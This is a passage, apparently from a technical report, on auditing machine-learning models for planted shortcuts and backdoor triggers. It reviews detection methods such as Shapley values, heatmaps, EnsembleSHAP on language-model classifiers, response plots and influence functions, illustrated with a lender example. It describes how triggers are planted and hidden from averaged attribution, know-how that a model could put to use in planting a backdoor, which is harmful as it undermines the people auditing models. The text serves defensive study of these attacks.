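In all these tests, the researchers knew where the planted feature was. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also help someone who did not know this. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of each dataset.

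To check that the models used these signals, they added a signal to pictures that a model had not assigned to the planted class and counted how many moved to that class. They considered a model flawed if more than 85% moved, and clean if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class.

Three measures compare the heatmaps of the flawed and clean models, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise:

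- The known-signal measure compares the flawed model's heatmap of a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' heatmaps of an untagged picture. A high value is bad, because someone who had only untagged pictures would see little difference.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps of a tagged picture. A high value is bad, because the clean model then looks like the flawed one.

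A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean model's heatmap with the ideal one. Comparing this variant with the known-signal measure shows how well each method separates the two models. The table gives the results for the hospital tag.

| Similarity to the ideal heatmap | Hands, flawed | Hands, clean | Knees, flawed | Knees, clean | Dogs, flawed | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
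| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Heatmaps from both the flawed and the clean models marked the tag, and on the dog pictures the clean models' heatmaps did so almost as strongly. With the plain gradient, the clean dog model's heatmap was closer to the ideal than the flawed model's. The flawed models' results might look impressive on their own, especially for guided backpropagation, so there is a strong case for always scoring a baseline model too. When the signal was a blurred background, all the methods struggled, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

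The cause-for-concern results are less clear than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the flawed and clean models' heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or only slightly better by their own guidelines, so the heatmaps did change. Whether that change is a warning depends on how much heatmaps differ between two clean models, and an audit has to measure this retraining variation.

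The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median rating of the flawed classifier.

| Explanation shown | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
|---|---|---|
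| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV results rejected the flawed classifier. Still, participants who had not been told about the signals and saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the clean one. The heatmaps seem to have made them less confident in the flawed classifier without giving them a clear reason to reject it.

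Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods, all gradient methods for neural networks, but not LIME, SHAP or permutation importance. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against inspecting gradient heatmaps by eye than against scoring the columns of a table. The lender also has an advantage over someone with only untagged pictures, because every loan has a referral code of 0 or 1. Any reasonable sample of reference rows will include both values, although it could easily lack a rare trigger.

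### Letting a classifier read the heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain evidence that people cannot see. They first showed that the earlier measures are hard to interpret. On the known-signal measure, an artificial heatmap that marked exactly the right place scored 1.000, but one of pure noise still scored 0.965.

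They then replaced the human reader with a classifier. They used two datasets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three planted signals: a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two groups using heatmaps from 70 models in each, then tested it on the remaining 30 in each, with new pictures. All the heatmaps came from integrated gradients, so this study did not test LIME or SHAP either.

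The table shows how often the classifier was right about a single heatmap, where guessing would give 50%. The "unaffected" columns cover pictures that lack the signal and come from classes in which nobody had planted it.

| Signal | dSprites, all | dSprites, unaffected | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
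| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The last column is the most surprising because the classifier was almost always right, even though Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person. They judged the heatmaps themselves rather than running a study with participants, but their judgement is consistent with the uncertainty of Adebayo and colleagues' volunteers.

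The paper's title overstates the result by calling the spurious correlations unknown. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models they had already labelled, 70 of which relied on the same signal it later had to detect. They did not specify where in the picture the signal was, but a lender that does not know what a partner might have planted would not have even these labelled examples.

Accuracy of about 80% would also cause many false alarms if planted shortcuts were rare. Suppose one file in 20 contains a shortcut, and the classifier misclassifies 20% of both sound and corrupted files. Only about 17% of its alarms would then be correct. An auditor could combine several heatmaps from the same model. A majority vote of five would be right 94% of the time if their errors were independent. But the model's peculiarities are likely to affect all five heatmaps, so the gain would be smaller.

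The experiment still supports comparing scores automatically before anyone inspects them. The lender can do this without examples of the planted feature by checking whether the candidate models' scores fall outside the normal range for its baseline and control models. A person must then judge whether the column responsible is legitimate.

The automated part of the audit is easier with tabular data. The referral code is in the same column for every applicant, so the lender can average that column's attribution scores over thousands of rows. In images, a given pixel may show a dog in one picture and sky in the next, so averaging scores pixel by pixel works only if the planted signal is always in the same place, as the square and stripe were.

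### Rehearsing the audit

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis. Developers train models that are certain to use a known feature, apply their planned methods, and check that the feature stands out. If it does not, finding no shortcut in the real model would be very weak evidence that none exists.

The lender could rehearse with its own records:

1. Copy the trusted loans, keeping equal numbers of repaid and defaulted ones, and shuffle the outcomes.
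2. Add a column of 0s and 1s that matches the shuffled outcome in 95% of rows.
3. Train a model with the planned settings and measure its accuracy on held-out rows.
4. Run the planned scoring and see where the new column ranks.

Without the new column, we would not expect any model to exceed 50% accuracy on the held-out rows. If the model gets close to 95%, it must be using the column, and the column's score should be far above those of income and debt. Those two may still get small scores, because a flexible model will fit some of the noise in the shuffled outcomes.

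This rehearsal is easy to pass, so a failure is a sign that something basic is wrong. For example, the scoring program might read the columns in the wrong order. Or the lender might have computed permutation importance on rows where the new column is random, which would give that column a score of about zero.

A harder rehearsal keeps the true outcomes and includes the whole comparison of baseline, control and candidate models. The lender would set aside some trusted rows to stand in for the partner's file and plant a column in them. It could try columns that match the outcome in 95%, 80% and 65% of those rows to find the weakest association the audit can detect. A model might ignore the weakest column because income and debt are better predictors, so the lender should change the column's values and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, a low score for the column is correct and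 does not count as a miss.

The lender should also run the comparison with nothing planted. Any column the comparison flags in these runs is a false alarm, and too many false alarms mean the threshold is too low.

Even if the audit finds the planted column in all 20 rehearsals, the lender can be 95% confident only that it would find such columns at least 86% of the time. At ten candidate models per rehearsal, this would require 200 candidate models, even if the lender reused the same baseline and control models. That is practical for small models of tabular data but could take too much computation for large neural networks.

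A method that detects one kind of planted feature may not detect another. In the bird experiments, SHAP gave watermarks more credit as the models came to rely on them, but its credit for the other four alterations did not rise consistently. A lender that has tested only a planted yes-or-no code should therefore repeat the test with a numerical column, with two copies of the same column, and with a signal that depends on a combination of columns.

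## Backdoor triggers: planted features that are rarely present

Averaging scores over many reference rows makes a shortcut such as the referral code easier to see, but it can hide a backdoor trigger, because few inputs contain one.

### How averaging hides a rare feature

Suppose a model adds δ to its prediction whenever a yes-or-no feature T is present:

f = δT + g(X)

Here g(X) is the contribution of all the other features. If a share p of the background rows has the feature, T adds δp to the average prediction. Its Shapley value is therefore δ(1−p) for an input with the feature and −δp for an input without it. If the same share of the reference rows has the feature, the mean absolute Shapley value is

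p·δ(1−p) + (1−p)·δp = 2δp(1−p)

The table gives the results for δ = 0.8, an effect large enough to turn a likely rejection into a likely approval.

| Share of rows with the feature (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Score for an input with the feature | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model responds to the feature equally strongly in every column of the table, but at p = 0.001 the average is lower than the 0.004 that the useless referral code scored by chance in the earlier baseline models. Measuring how far predictions move after a shuffle doesn't help, because that index is δ²p(1−p), which also shrinks 250-fold between p = 0.5 and p = 0.001.

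If one row in 1,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 reference rows has a 37% chance of including no such rows. In that case, the trigger's score is zero unless the background data contains the trigger.

### Scoring the rows that contain the trigger

The bottom row of the table shows that a triggered input gets a score close to the full 0.8 when the background data rarely or never contains the trigger. To detect the backdoor, the auditor therefore needs inputs with the trigger and has to look at the largest local scores as well as the average.

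Someone checking a finished model may have no inputs that contain the trigger. The lender, however, has the partner's file, and if that file taught the model to respond to a trigger, some of its rows normally contain it. The lender can score every row of the file instead of a sample. To avoid scoring rows with a model that has memorised them, the lender can split the file into five parts, train on the trusted data plus four of them, score the fifth, and repeat until all five are scored. The background rows should come from the trusted data.

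Suppose 80 of the partner's 20,000 rows contain a trigger that adds 0.8 to the prediction. The figures for income and debt are invented.

| Column | Mean absolute score | Average of the 20 largest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.085 | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.046 | 0.18 |
| Column with the trigger | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The average of the 20 largest scores is steadier than the largest score alone, which may come from one odd row. Legitimate columns can also have a few very large scores, so the lender should compute this average for its baseline and control models too.

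A trigger can also be an unusual value in a column the model already uses, such as income. The column's ordinary influence then hides the trigger's effect in the average. To find it, the lender can subtract the baseline model's score from the candidate model's score for each row and look at the largest changes.

### Triggers made of several columns

Some triggers work only when several columns have particular values at once, and Shapley values divide the credit among those columns. If four such values together add 0.8 to a prediction, have no effect unless all four are present, and never appear in the background data, each column scores 0.2. That is less than the largest scores for income in the table, so an auditor reading a list of single-column scores might not notice the trigger.

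Scoring the four columns as a group solves this. The calculation adds or leaves out all four together, as one player, and the group gets the full 0.8. Choosing the groups is difficult, since a table with 20 columns has 4,845 sets of four. The lender could start with columns that the same person or system filled in, and with columns whose scores rise in the same rows.

Comparing the two models' predictions for each row avoids the problem at first. If a trigger raises an applicant's predicted chance of repayment from 0.1 to 0.9, the change is 0.8 however many columns share the credit. The lender can sort the partner's rows by this change, then use attribution to see which columns explain the largest changes. Sound data also changes some predictions a lot, so a large change only justifies a closer look.

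### Finding trigger words in text

In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) tested how well attribution picks out trigger words in texts that contain them. The classifier they studied runs a language model on 1,000 copies of a text, each with a random 80% of its words hidden, and returns the most common label.

EnsembleSHAP scores each word by how often the subsets containing it produced the winning label. Suppose a text has three trigger words, every subset with at least one of them gets the attacker's label, and so do 20% of the other subsets. About 49% of subsets contain a trigger word, so the attacker's label wins with 59% of the votes. That label's share is 100% among the subsets that include a particular trigger word, but about 59% among those that include a particular ordinary word. The method reuses votes the classifier has already counted, so it takes a few hundredths of a second per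 text.

In the backdoor test, each text contained three trigger words. Each attribution method listed the five words with the highest scores, so at least two words on every list were harmless. Recall is the share of the trigger words that made the list. On IMDB film reviews, recall was 0.892 for EnsembleSHAP and 0.491 for ordinary Shapley values, or about 2.7 and 1.5 of the three words on average.

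With lists of ten words, the recall was:

| Method | SST-2 (short review extracts) | AG News (news summaries) | IMDB (full reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleSHAP | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.932 |
| Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.936 | 0.608 |
| LIME | 0.498 | 0.276 | 0.088 |

Ordinary Shapley values did almost as well on short texts, and their poor result on long ones may be mostly sampling error. Wang and Jia allowed 1,000 runs of the language model per text, enough for about 45 random orders of a 21-word text but only about five of a 200-word review. They also prove that EnsembleSHAP ranks words in the same order as the voting classifier's exact Shapley values, so the experiment is not evidence against Shapley values in principle.

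Another weakness of the comparison is that EnsembleSHAP explained the voting classifier, while the Shapley values and LIME explained the single language model inside it, because applying those two methods to the vote could take a million runs per text.

The test also used only texts in which the trigger had worked, so it measured how well the methods explain a known failure. An auditor usually has to discover the failure first. One way to do this is to list the five words with the highest attribution scores for every text in the candidate data, then count how often each word appears across the lists. A meaningless word that appears repeatedly in the lists for unrelated texts deserves attention.

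EnsembleSHAP offers a guarantee that Shapley values would not gain from sampling more orders. Wang and Jia prove a lower bound on how many altered features must appear in the list when the alteration changes the classifier's decision. On one set of photographs, with up to five altered patches and a list of the top 5% of patches, an average of 84% of the altered patches were guaranteed to appear. The guarantee covers only models that vote in this way.

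### Response plots for network traffic

An auditor can also look for a trigger without an example of it by trying out feature values. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues did this with models that detect attacks in network traffic. They planted a backdoor tied to the time-to-live field, a counter that stops packets from circulating forever. The backdoored models were at least 98.9% accurate on normal test data, and the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time.

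The models responded when the counter varied within a single connection, which rarely happens in normal traffic. In one of the two datasets, it varied in only 965 of more than 2.3 million connections. At that frequency p, 2δp(1−p) is below 0.001 even for an effect δ of 0.8.

Bachl and colleagues used partial dependence plots, which show

PD(w) = E[f(w, X_rest)]

The auditor sets the column to a value w in every row and averages the predictions to get one point on the curve, then repeats this for many values of w. Because the auditor chooses the values, it doesn't matter how rarely they occur in the data. If the trigger adds δ to the prediction whatever the other columns contain, the curve moves by the full δ at the trigger value.

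For a neural network with the backdoor, the curve showed the predicted chance of an attack falling sharply at certain low amounts of variation. This drop was suspicious because an expert would expect the column to have almost no influence. The drop was also narrow, so an auditor who tries only a few widely spaced values could miss it. A plot of one column can also miss a trigger that needs several columns at once.

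Bachl and colleagues plotted models without the backdoor for comparison, but said that a real defender would not have such models. The lender has them because it trains its own baseline models.

A strange curve does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. The models also depended on the average time-to-live, but there was no good technical reason for this. Attacks and normal traffic just happened to have different values in the datasets. The researchers point out that an attacker could exploit either pattern, so both are unwanted. The lender can likewise drop a column that doesn't belong in the model before it knows why the model relies on it.

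Dropping the column and retraining may also be safer than trying to repair the model. Neither removing little-used units nor further training on clean data removed the backdoor from the neural networks. Cutting little-used branches from random forests worked on one dataset, but on the other the trigger still succeeded about 30% of the time.

### Clustering explanations

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) returned to the time-to-live field in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, using a method that searches for groups of similar explanations. They trained a network on traffic records with 121 features and planted a trigger in 1% of the records.

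Their network behaves like a linear function for any one record, although the function differs between records. A feature's local contribution is its slope in that function multiplied by its value. The researchers computed these contributions for the records that the network classified as harmless and grouped records with similar contributions. They then compared each group's average with that of the largest group. Triggered records end up together, so their contributions are not diluted as they would be in an average over all the records.

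Two groups emerged, which differed most in their maximum time-to-live. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had the same unusual value, compared with three of about 38,600 in the larger one. To check that the network responded to this value, the researchers inserted it into the test records, which cut the network's detection rate for attacks from 91% to 5%. After they removed the connections that the trigger used, the network detected 91% of attacks with or without the trigger.

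When the trigger used two columns, both still stood out, but their contributions were smaller and the groups were less distinct. This would be expected if credit is split between the columns, although these contributions are not Shapley values. Høyheim and colleagues also warn that the result could be specific to the one synthetic dataset they used.

The method needs data that contains the trigger, but not a clean model or a clean dataset. It cannot distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or a strong correlation, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the result. Every network in the experiments had a backdoor, so the results do not show how often harmless data would produce a similar group. The lender could check this by also clustering the explanations from its baseline and control models.

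### Comparing units inside image networks

Attribution can score a network's internal units as well as its inputs. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a repair method that compares a clean image network with a backdoored one. SHARPEN runs both networks on the same triggered picture, estimates each unit's SHAP value, and calculates the difference between the two networks. The average absolute difference in a layer shows how much the backdoor changed that layer, and the largest differences within the layer indicate which units it affected most.

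In one example, the two layers just before the output differed most. SHARPEN then searches for small changes to the suspect units that disable the backdoor without lowering accuracy. Across three kinds of trigger on one network, it reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 98.7% and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

The method repairs a known backdoor well, but it needs pictures that contain the trigger, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding a backdoor. It also relies on unit 42 in the clean network corresponding to unit 42 in the backdoored one, which holds here because Sun and colleagues made the backdoored networks by continuing to train the clean ones on poisoned data. Units don't correspond in this way when two networks are trained from different random starting points, so an auditor who trains the baseline and candidate models separately should compare the scores of their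 inputs instead of their units.

Some attribution methods may not highlight a trigger even when the picture contains it. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues report in *Xplain* that integrated gradients and related methods struggle to show image triggers and how they interact with the rest of the picture. They propose a version that uses an additional reference picture. An auditor could test any such method on a backdoored model of their own before relying on it.

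### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

All these methods find features with a large effect on some inputs, but legitimate features can have large effects too. Khaddaj and colleagues, who used examples of a hat and a tennis ball to show that a trigger can look like any other feature, explain why the data alone cannot distinguish the two. Classical methods for removing corrupted data assume that the clean data follows some pattern, such as a bell curve, and treat points that don't fit as suspect. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so there is no general standard for calling a pasted hat corrupt and a tennis ball legitimate.

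*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most known kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. Its examples include a downloaded pre-trained model. Finding a small pattern that can change a model's predictions therefore does not show that anyone planted it.

Every defence therefore needs some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common ones:

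- Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as being small.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.
- The features needed for good accuracy each appear in more examples than an attacker can alter.

Any of these can be false. The last is unrealistic for many datasets, because models often need features that appear in only a few examples.

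Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the average output for examples with a feature, after training on data that contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

For instance, if the predicted chance of the attacker's label rises from 0.1 with no triggered rows to 0.9 with 80, the trigger's average strength is 0.01 per row. The assumption is that, for a chosen k, the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of examples.

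The argument for assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature is that a backdoor has to work. The model should not respond to the trigger without poisoned examples and should respond strongly with them, so its output must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

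The researchers checked the assumption on eight attacks against an image classifier, using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned. In seven, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUC was only 0.61, although the attack worked very well. They had estimated strength from models trained on random halves of the data, and in this case each half contained so many poisoned pictures that adding another made no difference. When they trained the models on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99.

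So a trigger can control a model and still have a measured strength of about zero. The steep rise has to happen at some value of k, but the auditor may have chosen a different one. Local Shapley values don't have this weakness, because they measure how the trained model responds to the feature, not the effect of one more training example.

A natural feature can also have a stronger effect than the trigger. Suppose 0.5% of loans carry a marker for a recent bankruptcy, which lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 0.5. The marker is rare and has a very large effect, so its scores look like those of a trigger. Deleting the rows with the marker would remove information that helps the model predict repayment. A trigger that adds only 0.3 would rank below the marker but could still change the decision for many borderline applicants, so the lender should also check columns further down the list.

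The lender can do better than a method that looks only at the data, because it knows what most columns mean and has its own records. If the bankruptcy marker appears in both datasets, it will have large scores in both models, so comparing them won't flag it. A trigger found only in the partner's file will show up as a difference between the two sets of scores.

Harmless rare features that are new in the partner's file will stand out too. If the partner lends to farmers, its file might include a marker for seasonal repayment that the lender has never used and that has a large effect on a few loans. The lender cannot tell this marker from a trigger using the scores alone. It would have to ask the partner what the marker means and check a sample of the loans against their original documents.

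## Finding the training rows that taught the feature

Once an audit has shown that the candidate models rely on the referral code, the lender has to decide which rows to reject. The simplest test is to leave out a group of suspect rows, retrain, and see whether the code's score falls back to its baseline. The group might be all the rows from one supplier, from one date range, or with the same code.

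### Leaving out one group at a time

Suppose the partner got 12,000 of its 20,000 rows from supplier A and 8,000 from supplier B. The table shows the code's mean absolute Shapley value on the lender's own reference rows in two possible cases. The numbers are invented, and each is an average over ten models.

| Candidate rows used in training | Only B's rows link code and outcome | Both suppliers' rows do |
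|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| A only | 0.006 | 0.102 |
| B only | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 0.004 |

In the first case, leaving out B lowers the score from 0.090 to 0.006, so the lender can reject B's rows and keep A's. In the second, leaving out either supplier barely changes the score, because the model can learn the link from the other's rows. A lender that left out only one supplier at a time would therefore clear both.

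Leaving out 8,000 rows also makes the training set smaller, so the lender should compare the result with that of leaving out 8,000 candidate rows at random. In the first case, a random 8,000 would include about 3,200 of B's rows. The model would still learn the link from B's other 4,800, so the score should stay high.

The lender can search by date in the same way. If one of 16 monthly batches is faulty, the lender can leave out half of them, see whether the score falls, and keep splitting the suspect group in half. This finds the batch in four rounds, but it is less reliable if several batches are faulty.

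Grouping rows by the code can give misleading results. Suppose the lender has 20,000 loans of its own, half of them repaid, and the code matches the outcome in 95% of the partner's rows. In the combined data, 72.5% of loans with code 1 are repaid, compared with 27.5% of those with code 0. Leaving out the partner's code 1 rows lowers the first figure to 50% and doesn't change the second. This halves the gap, but a model can still use the difference that remains.

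### Data Shapley

Leaving out one supplier at a time fails for the same reason as removing one feature at a time, and the Shapley value helps here too. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats the training rows, or whole sources of rows, as the players. A coalition's value is the performance of a model trained on it, and a row's Data Shapley value is its average marginal contribution to that performance.

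The lender can measure each supplier's contribution to the referral code's score instead of to the model's performance. When both suppliers' rows contain the link, adding A's rows raises the score by 0.098 if they come first and by 0.005 if they come second, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.0515. B's is 0.0545. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.106, whereas leaving out one supplier at a time lowers the score by only 0.005 for A and 0.008 for B.

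If the lender uses accuracy instead, it should measure accuracy on its own loans, because the rows that teach the code would look valuable on the partner's loans. Similarly, when Ghorbani and Zou adapted a model to a new setting, they measured performance on data from that setting, removed the rows with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable ones.

Two suppliers require only four training sets. With more players, Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders, as one can for features, and retrain after adding each row. Once performance is close to that of the full dataset, they stop and assign the remaining rows a value of zero for that order. This works because each new row tends to matter less as the training set grows (*Fast-DataShapley*, 2025). According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), stopping early introduces a bias no larger than the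 chosen threshold.

A single order could still require up to 20,000 training runs for the partner's file. Using 16 monthly batches as the players would reduce that to 16.

Ghorbani and Zou tested the method on three datasets with mislabelled examples. Checking rows from the lowest Shapley value upwards found the errors with the fewest inspections. Checking rows in leave-one-out order was about as good as checking at random for two of the three models.

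One study scored whole data sources, using records from 22 UK health centres to predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). This may explain the negative value, but the training set averaged only about 145 patients per centre, so the test could easily have missed a real age difference.

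### Training on random subsets

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of all the rows from the same set of retrained models. In one experiment, 50 of 50,000 training pictures contained a backdoor trigger, and removing a random half of the data did not stop the attack. A single poisoned picture therefore makes a difference only in much smaller subsets.

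Their measure, the average marginal effect, is the average change in the model's output when a row joins a random subset of the others. They estimate it as follows:

1. Choose a probability at random, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.
2. Include each row with that probability and train a model on the result.
3. Record the output of interest, such as the model's score for the wrong label on a triggered picture.
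4. Repeat many times, then use Lasso to predict the output from which rows were included.

After rescaling, a row's coefficient is its average marginal effect. If the probability in the first step is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this effect equals the Shapley value.

Because the method uses Lasso, it needs far fewer models than rows if only a few rows matter. If k of N rows matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k·log N. Lin and colleagues also add decoy variables that had no part in choosing the subsets. They set the threshold for flagging a row so high that decoys rarely pass it.

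In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method flagged.

| Items scored | Poisoned | Models trained (approx.) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pictures, trained from scratch | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 pictures, fine-tuned | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| 5,025 web sources of pictures, fine-tuned | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
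| 1,000 sources of book reviews, fine-tuned | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

"Fine-tuned" means that the researchers briefly trained the finished model further on each subset instead of starting again. For the 50,000 pictures, this took 7.9 seconds per model, compared with 108.5 seconds for training from scratch. Trained one after another at those speeds, the models in the first row would take about 16 days and those in the second about 41 hours.

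The high precision helps an auditor because nearly everything the method flags should be rejected. However, the researchers started each search from a prediction they knew was wrong because of the attack. The lender would first need to find such a prediction.

The method suits a rare trigger better than the referral code. If 80 of the partner's 20,000 rows contained a trigger, the lender would need about 18,000 models, assuming the same ratio of models to k·log N as in the table's first row. That would take five hours at one second per model. The model learns the referral code from thousands of rows, so the lender should score groups of rows in that case.

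Lin and colleagues also tested a two-stage search, which first identified suspect groups and then suspect people within them. They divided about 307,000 reviewers into 308 groups by date of first review and poisoned the reviews of 15 people in two of the groups. With 1,588 models, the search found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms. Searching directly for individuals with the same number of models found none of them.

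### Estimating removal without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a row from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from an older statistical technique. If one removes row z from n training rows, the loss on a test example changes by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on row z changes as the model's parameters change, and ∇L(z_test) does the same for the test example. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values.

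For example, take a model whose only parameter is a repayment rate, fitted by least squares to five loans, three of them repaid. The rate is 0.6. The approximation predicts that removing one repaid loan lowers the rate by 0.08, to 0.52, while retraining gives 0.50. Subtracting 0.08 for each of the three repaid loans gives 0.36, but retraining without them gives 0. With 20,000 loans, the error would be negligible for a single row but not for a large group. Koh and Liang left the problem of groups open, and *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) extends their method to address it.

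Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for a logistic regression. For a neural network, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, although Koh and Liang continued training the existing network instead of retraining it from scratch. The method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it does not apply directly to decision trees.

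Their hospital experiment resembles the lender's problem. They trained a logistic regression to predict readmission, using 127 features from about 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

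Inspecting the coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the "child" column. Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child and calculated how much every training row influenced that prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of changing a row's values, showed that the "child" column accounted for much of this influence.

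Only four training rows described children, which made that search easier. Lin and colleagues used influence functions to look for 20 poisoned pictures among about 50,000, and only two of the 20 ranked among the 190 most influential. When they left out individual pictures and retrained, many of the poisoned pictures had almost as little effect as clean ones, so a more accurate approximation than influence functions would not have solved the problem.

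There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Under the Influence*, a study of language models by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), notes that neural networks usually violate the method's assumptions and that leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to randomness in training.

### Which column of which row?

Koh and Liang's calculation for the "child" column combines the two kinds of attribution. Bacha and George (2025) develop this idea for images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, where they try to identify which parts of which training images were responsible for a prediction.

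They illustrate it with a model that has to learn y = x₁ + x₂. In every training row but one, x₂ is zero. The exception is (0, c), so only this row can teach the model about x₂. Ridge regression, which uses a penalty λ to keep the coefficients small, then predicts

t·c²/(c² + λ)

for the test point (0, t). With c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 1, the prediction is 0.8. Row attribution gives all of the 0.8 to the exceptional row, and the combined method gives all of it to x₂ in that row.

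In ridge regression, these contributions add up exactly to the prediction. A lender using this model could total them by supplier and column to see how much of an applicant's score came from the codes in B's rows. The total would not show what the score would be without B's rows, because removing them would also change the model's other coefficients.

For neural networks, Bacha and George compare the gradients of the loss on a training picture and a test picture. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the first picture should also reduce the loss on the second. They then calculate how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training picture.

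To test this on a shortcut, they added a red square to the training pictures of sheep but not to those of cows. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, GradCAM highlighted the sheep, because the picture had no square to highlight. The combined method pointed to training pictures of sheep and highlighted the square in them. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) had already described this advantage for text.

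Bacha and George also checked the maps numerically. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of a training picture's pixels, replaced the rest with average values, and trained the model on the result for one step. The loss on the matching test picture fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.083. This is good evidence that the maps find useful pixels, but one training step is a much weaker test than retraining the whole model.

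The combined method has a smaller advantage over ordinary attribution for the lender, because a code of 0 can get its own Shapley value. It would still help show which training rows led the model to use the code.

### Do the highest-scoring data really matter?

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested data attribution by removing training data and retraining from scratch. It used a tabular foundation model, which learns from many small tables and can then make predictions for a new table from a few labelled examples. The model was trained on 5,000 artificial tables. The program that generated them recorded each table's provenance, including whether it contained a shortcut, missing values or other complications.

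The researchers scored every table with influence functions, removed the top 5%, and trained a new model for the same number of steps. This lowered the average AUC on 22 real datasets by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four runs. Removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003. These results suggest that the ranking is informative, although four random removals are a small comparison group.

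Next, they considered only the tables with shortcuts and measured performance on tests that also contained shortcuts. They compared removing the highest-scoring of these tables with removing the same number at random. For influence functions, targeted removal lowered AUC by 0.030 more than random removal did. The paper's abstract instead gives falls of 0.043 for targeted removal and 0.016 for random removal, a difference of 0.027.

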